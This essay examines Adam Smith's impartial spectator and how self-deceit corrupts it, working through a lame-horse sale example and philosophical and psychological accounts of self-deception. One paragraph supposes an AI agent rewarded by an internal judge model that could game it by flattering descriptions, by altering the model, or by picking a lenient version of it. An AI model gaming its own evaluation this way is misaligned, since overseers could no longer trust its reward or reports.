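# Self-deceit and the corruptibility of an imagined impartial judge

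## What is the imagined impartial judge?

The impartial spectator, in the moral philosophy of the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith (1723–1790), is an imagined observer who is well informed and has no stake in the matter, and whose approval is the measure of right conduct. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith argued that people judge themselves the same way they judge others, by asking whether an onlooker could share the feelings and motives behind what they did. He revised the book for a sixth edition in 1790, and made some of the largest changes in the chapters of Part III on how people judge themselves.

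The observer can be corrupted because it exists only in the mind of the person it judges, who has the most to gain from a lenient verdict. Smith held that self-deceit was the source of half the disorders of human life. Self-deceit means holding a more favourable view of one's own conduct than one's evidence allows, because the true view would hurt. Psychologists have since run experiments on how people reach flattering verdicts about themselves, and the same problem could arise in an artificial agent that learns from the approval of a judge it models internally.

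### How a person becomes their own judge

Smith's theory begins with sympathy, by which he means fellow-feeling with any emotion, joy and anger as much as grief. Nobody can feel another person's feelings directly, so an onlooker imagines being in the other's situation and notices what he would feel there. He then approves or disapproves of the other's feelings by comparing them with his own, which Smith says are always the measure. If he would resent an injury as strongly as the victim does, he approves of the victim's resentment, and if he would resent it less, he thinks the victim is overdoing it. This applies to trifles too, so a man who laughs at a joke as hard as his neighbour does can hardly call the neighbour's laughter improper.

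We judge ourselves in the same way that we judge others. Smith argues that someone who grew up without any company could no more think about the rightness of his own feelings than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. Other people provide that mirror. We begin by criticising others, soon discover that they criticise us as freely, become anxious about how we appear, and so learn to look at ourselves as an onlooker would. Smith writes, "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons": the agent, who acts, and the judge, who looks on and tries to enter into the agent's motives. He insists that the judge cannot be the same in every respect as the person judged, any more than a cause can be the same as its effect.

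The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that people who see someone's conduct often misjudge it out of ignorance or interest, so people look instead to the feelings of a well-informed and impartial onlooker. Smith describes this as an appeal from a lower court, "the man without", meaning the public, to a higher one, "the man within the breast". The second phrase is his name for the impartial spectator as each person carries it in their own mind.

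This inner judge has feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with the ideal observer of the twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Firth, who watches human affairs without passion. Smith's spectator lacks only partial feelings, those that come from a stake in the dispute or from blind favour or dislike. He also develops from the attitudes of the society around him, so he may share its prejudices. A whole town can look down on the poor, and each resident's inner judge can agree, without any resident having deceived himself. This is a limit of Smith's theory, but it differs from self-deceit, in which a person misjudges his own case because it is his own.

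The best-known example in the book shows what the inner judge adds to ordinary benevolence. Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed the whole of China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life, and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing those hundred million strangers to save the finger. His feelings for distant people are too weak to explain the horror. Smith attributes it to the man within, who reminds him that he is only one of the multitude and that others would rightly detest him if he put himself so far ahead of them.

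### Why imagined approval pleases and imagined blame hurts

An imagined observer cannot materially reward or punish anyone, so his power over people needs an explanation. Part of Smith's answer is that people enjoy fellow-feeling for its own sake. He rejects the view that they enjoy agreement because it promises them help, since the pleasure of agreement and the pain of its absence come too quickly and on occasions too trivial. A man who tries to amuse the company and sees that only he is laughing feels mortified before he could have worked out any loss. If agreement pleases in itself, then imagined agreement can please too. Someone who has done a good thing in secret pictures how people would regard him if they knew, and enjoys their imagined approval.

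On that ground alone, though, people might be content with any applause, even if they had obtained it by fraud. Smith believes that they also want to deserve it, and he traces this wish to admiration. People admire certain qualities in others, want to have those qualities themselves, and can find out whether they have them only by looking at themselves from outside. Praise for something a person did not do therefore gives him little satisfaction, since it belongs to someone else. Smith compares it to compliments on the complexion of a woman who wears makeup. In his account, the wish to deserve approval serves to make people anxious to be fit for society, since the desire for approval alone would have made them want only to appear fit for it.

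Blame works in the same way, and more strongly. A man who has committed a terrible crime and is certain that nobody will find out still sees himself as others would see him, and feels the shame he would feel if they knew. Smith reports that some such criminals have confessed to crimes that no investigator would have traced to them, because even execution seemed easier to bear than their remorse. This is thin evidence, since he names no cases and people confess for other reasons too. Remorse also depends on the imagined judge working properly, and Smith grants large exceptions. Common thieves and highwaymen often feel hardly any remorse, and a person who habitually does something disgraceful can scarcely feel the disgrace.

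Smith noticed that sensible people shrug off praise they have not earned, yet unearned blame can wound them badly, which bears on how far the inner judge can stand alone. His main example is Jean Calas of Toulouse, an innocent man executed for murdering his own son, who seemed at the end to mind the disgrace more than the pain. Smith's explanation is that pain is generally sharper than pleasure, and that nobody knows perfectly what he is capable of, so other people's distrust feeds a doubt he already has. He generalises the second reason into a rule that the opinions of others matter to a person exactly in proportion to his uncertainty about his own judgment. Poets, who can never be sure that a poem is good, suffer terribly from critics, while mathematicians, who can prove their results, hardly notice neglect. By the same rule, a person who is unsure whether he acted well will be unusually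 eager to hear that he did.

### Four ways to win approval

The judge reaches a verdict on conduct by applying a standard to an account of the facts, motives and circumstances. Smith does not explicitly separate the account from the standard, but the division fits what he describes. He writes that selfish passions can lead the man within to make a report which the real circumstances of the case do not justify. This can happen because the judge received a distorted account or because the standard itself had shifted.

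Smith denies that people originally make moral judgments as a court does, by starting with a rule and asking whether the case falls under it. Someone who sees a man murdered by a trusted friend feels horror before thinking of any rule about murder. The standard therefore has to include the feelings an impartial onlooker would have about such conduct, as well as any rules people later draw from those feelings.

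A person who wants a favourable verdict can change his conduct, his account of it, the standard, or which judge he consults and when. Smith holds that the wish to deserve approval exists to make people really fit for society. If so, only a change of conduct serves the judge's purpose, because the other three changes give the person the pleasure of approval without improving how he acts. Smith comes close to this thought in a remark about people who scheme for praise. A man who has bribed all the judges may win his lawsuit, but the verdict cannot assure him that he was in the right. He would never have bribed them if he had gone to court only to learn whether he was in the right, but he also wanted to win.

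### A seller and a lame horse

Suppose a man has a horse to sell. It walks well when it leaves the stable and goes lame after an hour on a hard road. He has seen this happen three times. The horse would fetch £40 if it were sound and £15 if it were lame. A buyer arrives who needs a horse for long journeys. The seller brings it out fresh, says nothing about the leg and takes the £40. That evening he wonders what an impartial onlooker would think of him.

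He can change his conduct. The next morning he can find the buyer, tell him about the leg and give back £25. Had he asked himself the question a day earlier, he could have spoken up in the yard and taken the lower price. Either way, a real stranger who knew everything would give him the approval he imagines, and it costs him the £25 that the other three methods let him keep.

The seller can change the account he gives his inner judge. He reflects that the roads were wet on all three days, so the horse was probably just stiff, and that the buyer looked like a man who would ride gently. He still believes that it is wrong to hide a known lameness, but he has persuaded himself that he knew of none. The inner judge acquits him, and the acquittal is correct given that account.

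The seller can admit every fact, including his silence and the reason for it, but judge them by a different standard. He tells himself that every dealer hides something, that buyers know it, and that a buyer who does not try a horse on a hard road has himself to blame. He need not invent a new morality to do this. In Part VI of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith observes that people compare themselves with two standards, an idea of exact propriety and the level that most of their friends and rivals actually reach, and that their attention moves between the two. The seller has cheated by the standard of exact propriety, but he may look rather honest if he attends only to how horse dealers usually behave.

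Finally, the seller can leave the facts and the measure alone and choose who judges him, or when. He can imagine telling the story to the other dealers at the fair, who would laugh. Smith warns that moral feelings are most easily corrupted when an indulgent and partial spectator is close by and the impartial one is far away. The seller can also put off the question until he has spent the money on a new roof and can't repay it. He avoids asking the impartial onlooker at the right time because he knows the onlooker would still condemn him.

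A false acquittal does not always come from self-deceit. Suppose the horse had never gone lame while the seller owned it, a farrier had examined its legs and found nothing, and it broke down a week after the sale. The seller's account of the horse would be false, but it would be an honest mistake because his evidence supported it. An onlooker who learned everything might think he should return some of the money without thinking him a cheat. In the original story, he knows the horse was lame for three days and explains it away, so his account is biased. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether he would blame wet roads for the three lame days if he were the one buying the horse.

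The same reversal exposes a convenient standard, since the seller would hardly accept "every dealer hides something" from a man who had sold him a lame horse. But a changed standard is harder to condemn immediately than a biased account, because standards sometimes ought to change. Smith describes the wise man's idea of right conduct as something he improves daily by carefully observing himself and others. A dealer who once thought silence harmless and now thinks it fraud has also changed his standard. The seller's change counts against him because he made it after the sale, it let him keep £25, and he had learned nothing new about horses, buyers or fairness in the meantime. In practice the two faults also occur together. "I never lied, I only kept quiet" is factually true, but "only" implies a lenient standard.

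### Approval as reward

Smith calls self-approval the reward that Nature bestows on good behaviour under misfortune, and he thinks it is exactly proportioned to how good the behaviour is. A man earns almost none for staying calm after scratching his finger, and a great deal for staying calm after losing his leg to a cannon shot. In the study of learning, by people or by machines, "reward" has a narrower sense. It means the signal that tells a learning agent how good an outcome or a thought was. The agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the signal and less likely to repeat whatever lowered it.

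That definition does not require a human being, so a designer could propose Smith's arrangement for a machine. The agent would describe its plans and actions to an internal model of a judge and receive reward according to the model's approval. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has hypothesised that human beings have an innate reward of roughly this kind, which he calls Approval Reward.) Like the horse seller, the agent could act better, give the model a flattering description, alter the model so that it approved of more, or consult whichever version of the model approved most readily. Each of these would raise the reward, and no one could tell from the reward alone which had raised it. Smith's seller also has a separate wish to deserve the approval he gets, which is why undeserved praise can leave him uneasy, but a machine would have that wish only if its designers or its training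 had put it there.

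## How does Smith say the inner judge is corrupted?

People who wish to deserve approval have a reason to examine themselves honestly, but also a reason to avoid doing so, because they may find that they deserve less than they hoped. Smith describes how people respond to this conflict in Part III, chapter 4 of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Having just explained how partial company misleads the inner judge, he adds that selfish passions can distort the judge's report even when a fair onlooker is present.

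### Before acting

People examine their conduct when they are about to act and again after they have acted. Smith thinks they are biased both times, and most biased beforehand, when an honest verdict could still change what they do.

To judge himself, a person has to imagine leaving his own place, but a strong passion keeps pulling him back there, where everything that concerns him looks bigger than it is. He only briefly glimpses how the matter would look to someone else, and even those glimpses are not quite accurate. He also cannot easily allow for the error, because a passion seems reasonable to a person for as long as he feels it. Smith credits this last point to the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche.

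Smith's example, later in the same chapter, is a man in a rage who thinks that his enemy's death would hardly make up for the wrong he has suffered, which may have been a very slight provocation. He may believe, as his neighbours do, that revenge should fit the injury, but he has misjudged the size of the injury, so the fault lies in the account that reaches his inner judge. Most of what Smith describes here is a fault of this kind, because his words for the effect of passion ("discolour", "magnified") are about seeing.

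In *Self-Deceit and Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Samuel Fleischacker points out that knowing about the bias helps little. His wife knows that hunger makes her irritable, yet before lunch she regularly insists that real features of her surroundings are annoying her. He also doubts that anyone could get rid of the bias, because passion is what moves people to act, and a judge with no passions would do nothing. Trying to see past one's passions is itself an action, so a person would have to rely on a passion to do it.

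This makes the trap look harder to escape than it is, because different passions distort different things. Smith blames the selfish ones, and in his story of the earthquake in China a stronger love, the love of what is honourable and noble, overcomes them. A horse seller's strong desire to be an honest dealer is also a passion, but it does not make the £40 look any larger. It may still mislead him by making him eager to conclude that he is already honest.

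The economist Vernon Smith (2025), in *Of the nature of self-deceit*, is more hopeful about the heat of the moment. He agrees that feeling overwhelms calm thought, but he thinks the feelings drive useful rules that people have learned without noticing. This fits everyday conduct, where most people are polite and pay their debts without deliberating, but it is less reassuring about the man in a rage, whose feelings are pushing him towards murder.

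### After acting

Once the passion has passed, the agent can judge what he did almost as a stranger would, since it now matters to him about as little as it always did to the stranger. But this judgment often comes too late. Smith says it may produce only regret, which does not always keep people from making the same mistake again.

Smith thinks people are seldom quite honest even when they judge their conduct after their passions have cooled. Their opinion of their own character depends entirely on what they think of their past conduct, and thinking ill of themselves is painful, so they often deliberately ignore the circumstances that would count against them. He compares someone who does face those circumstances to a surgeon whose hand does not tremble when he operates on himself. Some people even try to revive the passion that misled them by stirring up old hatreds and half-forgotten resentments.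 They continue to be unjust merely because they were unjust once and are ashamed to see it.

These two evasions work differently. The horse seller who has taken his £40 can leave the three lame days out when he thinks about the sale, so that his account lacks a fact. Or he can remember them but dwell on how the buyer sneered at his stable and tried to beat down the price, until he is angry again and £40 seems no more than the man deserved to pay. His account may then include every fact, but he has chosen to judge himself while angry, as he was during the sale, because he would not acquit himself when calm. This second evasion is also worse for the buyer, because it leaves the seller hostile to him.

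Fleischacker explains why the evening's judgment is so hard to face. People know they change little, so if they were contemptible last year they probably still are. They feel shame, which he describes as the feeling that others despise them. They also fear punishment, the effort of making amends, victims who may refuse the amends, and trying to reform and failing. He adds that it is difficult to do anything, even to improve, while seeing oneself as weak and contemptible. His evidence is that friends of his who judge other people's conduct quickly and accurately get defensive when anyone questions theirs. This is one observer's impression, as Smith's is, and neither writer shows how common the evasion is, or how anyone can avoid a fact on purpose without already knowing it.

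### Solitude, friends and factions

In the chapter before the one on self-deceit, Smith writes that a person who is alone feels too strongly whatever relates to himself, and overrates the favours he has done and the injuries he has suffered. The inner judge often needs a real spectator to wake him up. A spectator who does not indulge the person does this best, so a stranger's conversation improves his temper more than a friend's does. A grieving man grows calmer the moment a visitor walks in, though if he is weak he soon breaks down again. A child learns self-command at school, from playmates who have no reason to indulge it. Smith advises people in trouble to live among strangers and not to avoid even their enemies, and he advises the fortunate to seek out people who can value them only for their character.

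Solitude distorts what the inner judge has to go on, because people alone exaggerate the favours they have done and the injuries they have suffered. Indulgent company changes whom they accept as a judge, and Smith's fullest example is war. Only neutral nations can watch a war impartially, and they are almost out of sight. Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his hostility, and he pleases them best by enraging the enemy. They admire an ambassador who dupes a foreign minister. They take a man for a fool if he would rather suffer an unfair advantage than take one, though everybody would love him in private life. None of this requires a factual mistake, since the citizen can know that his country broke a treaty while the people whose opinion he cares about do not mind.

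If such company lasts, it can also supply a new standard. Smith finds this in political and religious factions, whose conduct he thinks is often more atrocious than that of nations at war. Even the most ferocious patriot, he says, never seriously asked whether he should keep his word to a foreign enemy, but learned men furiously debated whether to keep it with rebels and heretics. A churchman who concluded that promises to heretics did not bind him had no need to hide from himself that he had broken one. The few people who stay fair in such times have no influence, because both parties despise them for it. Smith calls faction and fanaticism by far the greatest corrupters of moral feeling.

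Whether a partisan is also deceiving himself depends on how he acquired his standard. Someone who grew up in the party and never heard its doctrines questioned may simply hold a false belief. But he has less excuse if he would call it treachery for heretics to break their word to him.

War can distort the account too. A soldier may have a duty to refuse quarter, meaning to kill enemies who ask for mercy. Smith thinks a man who has had to do this several times learns to make light of the suffering he causes, to ease his own mind. The man still believes that suffering matters, but he no longer notices how much of it there is.

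### When everybody condemns

All these influences make the inner judge too lenient, but he can also become too severe. Suppose everyone loudly condemns a man for something he did not do. The man's inner judge knows the facts and ought to correct the error, but Smith says in Part III, chapter 2, that the judge often falters and absolves him only "with fear and hesitation". The clamour may not reverse the judgment, but it makes the judgment so unsteady that the innocent man no longer gets any peace from it. Smith compares the inner judge to the demigods of the poets, who are partly immortal and partly mortal. He appears divine when he judges steadily by what deserves praise or blame, and shows his mortal side when ignorant people confound him.

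Of the four ways to win approval, unjust public blame comes closest to a change of judge, because the public's judgment overwhelms that of the man within. But the accused did not choose the change and gains nothing from it. Although his account is complete and his standard is sound, he still cannot quite acquit himself. Smith thinks undeserved applause lacks this power because sensible people dismiss it.

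An innocent man in this position can appeal to God, whom Smith describes as a judge nobody can deceive. In the next chapter, however, Smith says that fanatics attribute all their own prejudices and hatreds to God. Anyone who appeals to a higher judge in his own mind has to imagine that judge, and may do so wrongly.

Smith rewrote the paragraph on the demigod late in life. D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, the editors of the Glasgow edition of Smith, explain that Sir Gilbert Elliot raised an objection to the first edition of 1759. His letter is lost, but they infer from Smith's reply that Elliot asked how conscience could ever be better than popular opinion if it merely reflects society's attitudes. In the second edition, of 1761, Smith answered that people can imagine a spectator free from the ignorance and skewed perspective of real ones. He still held that the inner court got its authority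 largely from the public court whose decisions it so often reversed.

The next three editions differ little from the second. In the sixth, published in 1790, Smith replaced the remark about borrowed authority with the claim that the two courts rest on different principles, the public one on the desire for praise and the inner one on the desire to deserve it. Raphael and Macfie take this as a sign that he had become more sceptical of popular opinion. If the inner judge's authority no longer comes from the public, even a unanimous public has no claim to overrule him, though it can still frighten him.

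According to Smith's own preface, the chapter on self-deceit is among those he altered most for the 1790 edition. Raphael and Macfie report that he also added reflections on self-command to chapter 3. The passages on solitude, war and faction are in the middle of that discussion, and the opening sentence of chapter 4, about an impartial spectator "at a great distance", echoes their wording. Those passages and that sentence probably all date from 1790. Smith also added a chapter to Part I on how people's admiration for the rich and the great corrupts their moral feelings. Raphael and Macfie see development across the editions and no fundamental change, but the older Smith clearly wrote more about the harm that society can do to a person's judgment.

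### The argument against a moral sense

Immediately after his account of self-deceit, Smith uses it against a rival theory he had learned as a student. Francis Hutcheson, Professor of Moral Philosophy at Glasgow from 1730 to 1746, taught him there in the late 1730s. According to Raphael and Macfie, Hutcheson held that people have a single "moral sense", a capacity to feel approval that resembles the sense of beauty.

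Smith argues that people do not judge their own conduct with a special sense that perceives the beauty or ugliness of passions. If they did, they would judge themselves more accurately than they judge others, because this sense would perceive their own passions directly and other people's only from a distance. In fact, they judge themselves less accurately.

The argument assumes that a sense works better on what is close to it, but Smith had one chapter earlier denied something very like this. He observed that an immense landscape seemed only to cover his little window, and that he could compare its size with the room's only by imagining himself somewhere else. He used this to explain why people's own small interests look larger to them than other people's great ones. A defender of Hutcheson could quote the passage against him, since a moral sense might exaggerate what is near just as the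 eye does.

It is also doubtful that people see their own passions clearly. Smith says that a man who grew up alone would hardly ever think about his passions, although nothing is more immediately present to him. He also says that a person may not know how much he acted from love of praise and how much from the wish to deserve it.

A defender of Hutcheson could find a better reply in Smith's chapter on self-deceit. Smith says that after acting, people deliberately turn their eyes from the circumstances that would condemn them. Refusing to look at those circumstances does not show that they lack the ability to judge them. Fleischacker quotes a remark by Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher, that some people misjudge everything connected with themselves yet judge excellently in all other matters. If they judge everyone else well, their standard is presumably sound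 and only their account of themselves is faulty.

Smith could answer by asking how people correct the bias. If a man sees his conduct properly only after imagining how it would look to an outsider, he cannot trust his moral sense in his own case until he has done so. A follower of Hutcheson might accept that, since Hutcheson himself gave the approval of a spectator a prominent place, according to Raphael and Macfie. They also think Hutcheson never gave a good explanation of how people judge their own actions.

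So the argument gives Smith's theory a modest advantage, but it does not show that there is no moral sense. If judging oneself means leaving one's own place in imagination, we should expect passion to make it harder than judging a neighbour. A defender of Hutcheson can explain the same fact, but must add an assumption about what interferes with the moral sense.

### Half the disorders of human life

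Smith thinks self-deceit causes half the disorders of human life, but he does not try to count them. In the previous chapter he names a different "great source" of misery and disorder, the habit of overrating the difference between permanent situations, such as poverty and riches. He tells of a king of Epirus who listed all the conquests he planned and said that afterwards he would enjoy himself with his friends over a bottle. His favourite asked what was stopping him now. The king's mistake about what will make him happy may lead him to start several wars, but he can make it without thinking better of his own conduct than the evidence allows.

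Fleischacker defends the claim about self-deceit by arguing that self-deceit lets motives such as greed or cruelty operate, rather than competing with them. Few people set out to do what they recognise as greedy, so a man about to cheat his employer tells himself that he deserves the money. Afterwards self-deceit hides from him what he did, so he never reforms, and he cheats again. Fleischacker adds that people turn fiercely on anyone who threatens to expose them, though he is not sure that Smith had this in mind.

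On this reading "half" cannot be a share of a total, because the same theft counts under both greed and self-deceit. The claim is then that much wrongdoing would not happen if the wrongdoer saw it plainly, and Smith's own examples limit even that. His habitual thieves have little sense that their conduct is base, so they have little to hide from themselves. His man in a rage trembles beforehand and knows that he is breaking a rule he holds sacred, but he may still kill. Self-deceit matters most in people who want to think themselves decent and also want something that decency forbids. They may be the majority, but neither writer offers evidence of how much of the world's harm they do.

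### Would seeing ourselves force us to reform?

Smith writes that if we saw ourselves as others see us, or as they would "if they knew all", we would generally have to reform, because we could not otherwise endure the sight. He treats these two views as alternatives, but they can differ a great deal, since others may think better of a man than the facts warrant. In Part III, chapter 2, Smith describes a liar who entertains the company with adventures that never happened. The liar sees himself as he believes his listeners see him, and is full of admiration.

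The claim therefore rests on the view of people who know everything. No real spectator has that view because, as Raphael and Macfie note, an outside observer usually lacks information that the agent has, while the agent may fail to overcome his partiality for himself. Seeing oneself that way requires both the agent's information and a stranger's fairness.

Even then, a person who cannot endure the sight of himself may not reform. He can look away again, as the chapter says people do, or he can stop caring. Smith says that only complete insensibility to honour and infamy frees a great criminal from remorse. He regards that state as the vilest of all but does not think it impossible. The person can also despair, which is more likely if Fleischacker is right that people find it hard to act while they despise themselves.

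People may also know what is right and still fail to do it. Fleischacker says that most of the moral problems he meets in ordinary life are temptations to do what he already thinks wrong, such as telling a ticket seller that his children are younger than they are to save a few dollars. His difficulty in such cases is getting himself to act on his judgment.

The prediction is most plausible for someone who still cares what others would think, cannot look away, and believes he can change. Smith does not rely on people meeting those conditions. As a remedy, he proposes general rules that people form while watching the conduct of others, whom they judge more fairly than themselves.

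## How can anyone deceive themselves?

Smith says that after people act, they "purposely turn away" from whatever might condemn them, but a person who avoids a fact on purpose seems to know it already. When the horse seller deceives the buyer, the seller knows about the leg and the buyer does not. To deceive himself that evening, the seller has to both know about the leg and not know about it.

He would have to believe that the horse was lame and, at the same time, that it was merely stiff. He would also have to play a trick on himself while knowing how the trick worked, which ought to spoil it. Immanuel Kant wrote that deliberately deceiving oneself seems to be a contradiction, because deception requires a second person. In 1980 the philosopher Mary Haight concluded that self-deception cannot happen. Few philosophers have agreed, because there seem to be so many real cases, such as parents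 who ignore plain signs that their child is taking drugs. Most have tried to explain how self-deception is possible, and they disagree about whether a self-deceiver needs a plan.

### A divided mind

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that self-deceivers do have a plan, and he treated the mind as divided to explain how this is possible. Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception* quotes the central passage of his 1985 essay "Deception and Division". On his account, the seller first believes, on his evidence, that the horse was probably lame. That belief moves him to do something that will make him believe the opposite. He may only turn away from the evidence, but he must do so in order to acquire the new belief, and the old belief must survive alongside it.

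A person can hold two contradictory beliefs if he never puts them together, so Davidson supposes that a boundary in the mind keeps them apart. The philosopher David Pears proposed a stronger division, in which part of the mind forms around the wish for the false belief and acts as a separate agent, keeping the truth from interfering. Mark Johnston objected that such a part has no obvious interest in the deception. If it can bear to know that the horse was lame, it is hard to see why it would work to protect the rest of the man from knowing. Davidson's boundary does not raise that question, but it explains little unless we can say more about it than that it keeps the two beliefs apart.

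In the late 1970s the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to detect the hidden belief by playing people recordings of voices, including their own. Some people who said that their own voice was someone else's still showed the change in the skin's electrical activity that tends to go with recognising it. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people both believed and disbelieved that the voice was theirs. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, replies that the body may react to a voice without the person believing anything about whose it is. Other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the response may show only that a voice is familiar.

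In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in cold circulating water for as long as they could bear. They then told some participants that a healthy heart went with higher tolerance and others that it went with lower tolerance, and repeated the test. People tended to shift their tolerance in the healthy direction, but most denied that they had tried to. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of those who denied it unconsciously knew they had tried. Mele thinks this hidden belief isn't needed to explain the result. In his view, to keep an arm in the water longer, a person needs only to want a healthy heart and to believe that lasting longer would be a sign of one, and he need not believe, at any level, that this is why he is doing it.

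People can still deceive themselves on purpose if they can rely on forgetting. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster, who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. This isn't paradoxical, because Ike writes the lie and believes it at different times. But forgetting can't explain the horse seller, who acquits himself on the evening of the sale, before he has forgotten anything.

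### A wish instead of a plan

Mele thinks the puzzle comes from comparing self-deception with lying. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing him to believe something false, and people do this by accident. Mele once told his son that his keys were on a desk because he mistakenly thought they were. A person could likewise cause himself to believe something false without intending to or knowing the truth. Self-deception differs from an ordinary mistake in that a desire has biased how the person treats his evidence.

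Mele gives four conditions that together are enough for someone to deceive himself into a belief. The belief is false, his desires bias how he treats the relevant evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and his evidence supports the opposite belief better. The seller meets all four if the horse really was lame. If it had only been stiff, his belief would be true, and Mele would not say that he was deceived in holding it. But his reasoning would have been just as bad, and he would have satisfied his inner judge just as easily.

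Mele's examples show how a desire can bias someone without his planning to deceive himself. An author whose paper has been rejected believes that the referees misunderstood it, until he rereads their comments weeks later and sees that they were right. A student whose classmate refuses to date him thinks she is playing hard to get. Other people focus on welcome evidence, or look for evidence only where they are likely to find what they want. People also ordinarily tend to look for instances that confirm a hypothesis they are testing, so a desire may bias them just by influencing which hypothesis they test. Once the seller asks himself whether wet roads could make a horse stiff, he will easily remember horses that were stiff after rain.

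In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda made the danger sound modest, women who consumed a lot were as convinced as the others. These women may have deceived themselves without setting out to, by looking harder for flaws in the article or reading it less carefully.

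The comparison with the men makes it unlikely that heavy consumers of caffeine simply knew more about it. But a healthy woman who has drunk coffee for years does have some evidence that it is harmless. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to tell motivated bias from other bias among the field's unsettled basic questions. Showing that a particular person has deceived himself is harder still, because one would have to know what evidence he had and how he would have weighed it without the desire.

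Some philosophers think Mele's account relies too much on desire to explain self-deception. William Talbott points out that people don't always deceive themselves when they strongly want something to be true. A driver who hears a strange noise from his brakes on a steep mountain road badly wants them to be sound, but he doesn't conclude that they are. Talbott thinks people deceive themselves when they have an unconscious intention to do so. Mele replies that something must then explain why they form the intention on some occasions and not others, and that whatever explains this may explain the bias without the intention.

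Mele's own explanation is that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would do them more harm. The driver might die if he wrongly trusted his brakes, but the seller risks very little by wrongly thinking himself honest, because somebody else is going to ride the horse. If Mele is right, we should expect people to deceive themselves especially easily about the wrongs they do to others, since the victims suffer most of the harm. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez points out that this explanation is incomplete, because someone may have every incentive to deceive himself and still not do it.

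A second objection is that self-deceivers often behave as if they knew the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Ellen, who claims to be doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher, and feels dread when an email about her performance arrives. Mele answers that Ellen would act this way if she only suspected that she was failing, and she can suspect this while still believing that she isn't. Some critics think suspicion is too weak to explain people whose behaviour consistently contradicts what they say. Defenders of Mele's view reply that someone who knows the truth and merely avoids thinking about it has not been deceived.

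### An advantage in deceiving others

Mele's account explains how a wish can bias a belief, but not why human beings are like this. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers thinks that self-deception helped people to deceive one another. A liar may give himself away with shifty eyes or a croaky voice, but he is less likely to do so if he believes what he says. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel add that self-deception spares people the mental effort of keeping up a lie, makes them seem more confident, and can reduce the punishment if others discover the deception. They think one person can be both deceiver and deceived because some mental processes are separate from others, as conscious memories are from unconscious ones.

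The evolutionary theory fits the seller best while he is still in the yard, where a sincere look might help him get the £40. It explains less about the evening, after the buyer has gone, although a seller who sincerely thinks he knew nothing may fare better if the buyer comes back to complain. Smith's explanation, that it hurts people to think ill of themselves, applies that evening even if the buyer never returns. Both can be true, because the evolutionary theory explains why the tendency exists and Smith describes what the person feels.

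The theory also does not require the seller to keep a hidden true belief. Mele argues that it works better without one, since an unconscious belief might show in the body just as a conscious one does. If evolution favoured self-deception because it conceals lies, it should have favoured the kind in which the person never comes to believe the truth.

Steven Byrnes rejects the idea of an evolved instinct for strategic self-deception, though he thinks ordinary motivated reasoning is real and important. He thinks people learn all their ideas about the world from scratch, so genes cannot make them confused about one particular topic. He compares this to training a program to recognise images when the programmer doesn't control the pictures. No change to the training code would leave the program confused only about the tyres of one model of car. His argument is strong against an inborn blindness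 to particular facts, provided the brain does learn this way. It is weaker against a general tendency to avoid painful thoughts. If shame hurts, people could learn to avoid whatever causes it without any instinct for deception.

### What a stranger would accept

If people could believe whatever they wanted, their inner judge would never condemn them. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that they cannot, because people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to remember different ones. Someone who wants to believe that he will do well in his studies may recall his successes more than his failures, and then think he has judged himself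 fairly.

Kunda's dispassionate observer closely resembles Smith's impartial spectator. The seller can blame wet roads because it did rain on the three days and horses do get stiff. If the roads had been dry, or the horse had gone lame thirty times, he might have had to admit that he cheated. But how far he can deceive himself depends on how much ambiguity he can find, and a clever man can usually find more. Kunda notes that people may even be able to justify opposite conclusions on different occasions.

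People are sometimes more careful when they must answer to real people. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those told they would have to justify their opinions to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. Telling them helped only if it was done before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took in the evidence. But these people had no reason to prefer either verdict, so the experiments do not show that people judging themselves would do as well.

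The seller might try to get the same benefit by imagining a stranger he has to answer to. This does make some excuses harder to accept, since he can hardly imagine a stranger being satisfied with "I needed the money". But the imagined stranger knows only what the seller tells him. A real one might ask whether the horse had ever limped on a dry road, or talk to the stable boy, while the imagined one asks only the questions that occur to the seller, who would rather not think of the awkward ones. So picturing another person gives him a different viewpoint but no new facts, and the viewpoint is still his own idea of what a stranger would think. Experiments can test whether people bend that idea in their own favour.

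### Turning away on purpose

Two phrases in Smith's chapter seem to favour Davidson, because they suggest that the self-deceiver knows what he is doing. But Smith uses one of them, "secretly conscious", to describe a man in a rage who knows that he is breaking his own rule. This man shows what philosophers call weakness of will, acting against one's own judgment, rather than self-deceit. He is less aware of how wrong he is than he will be afterwards, but he has not persuaded himself that he is right.

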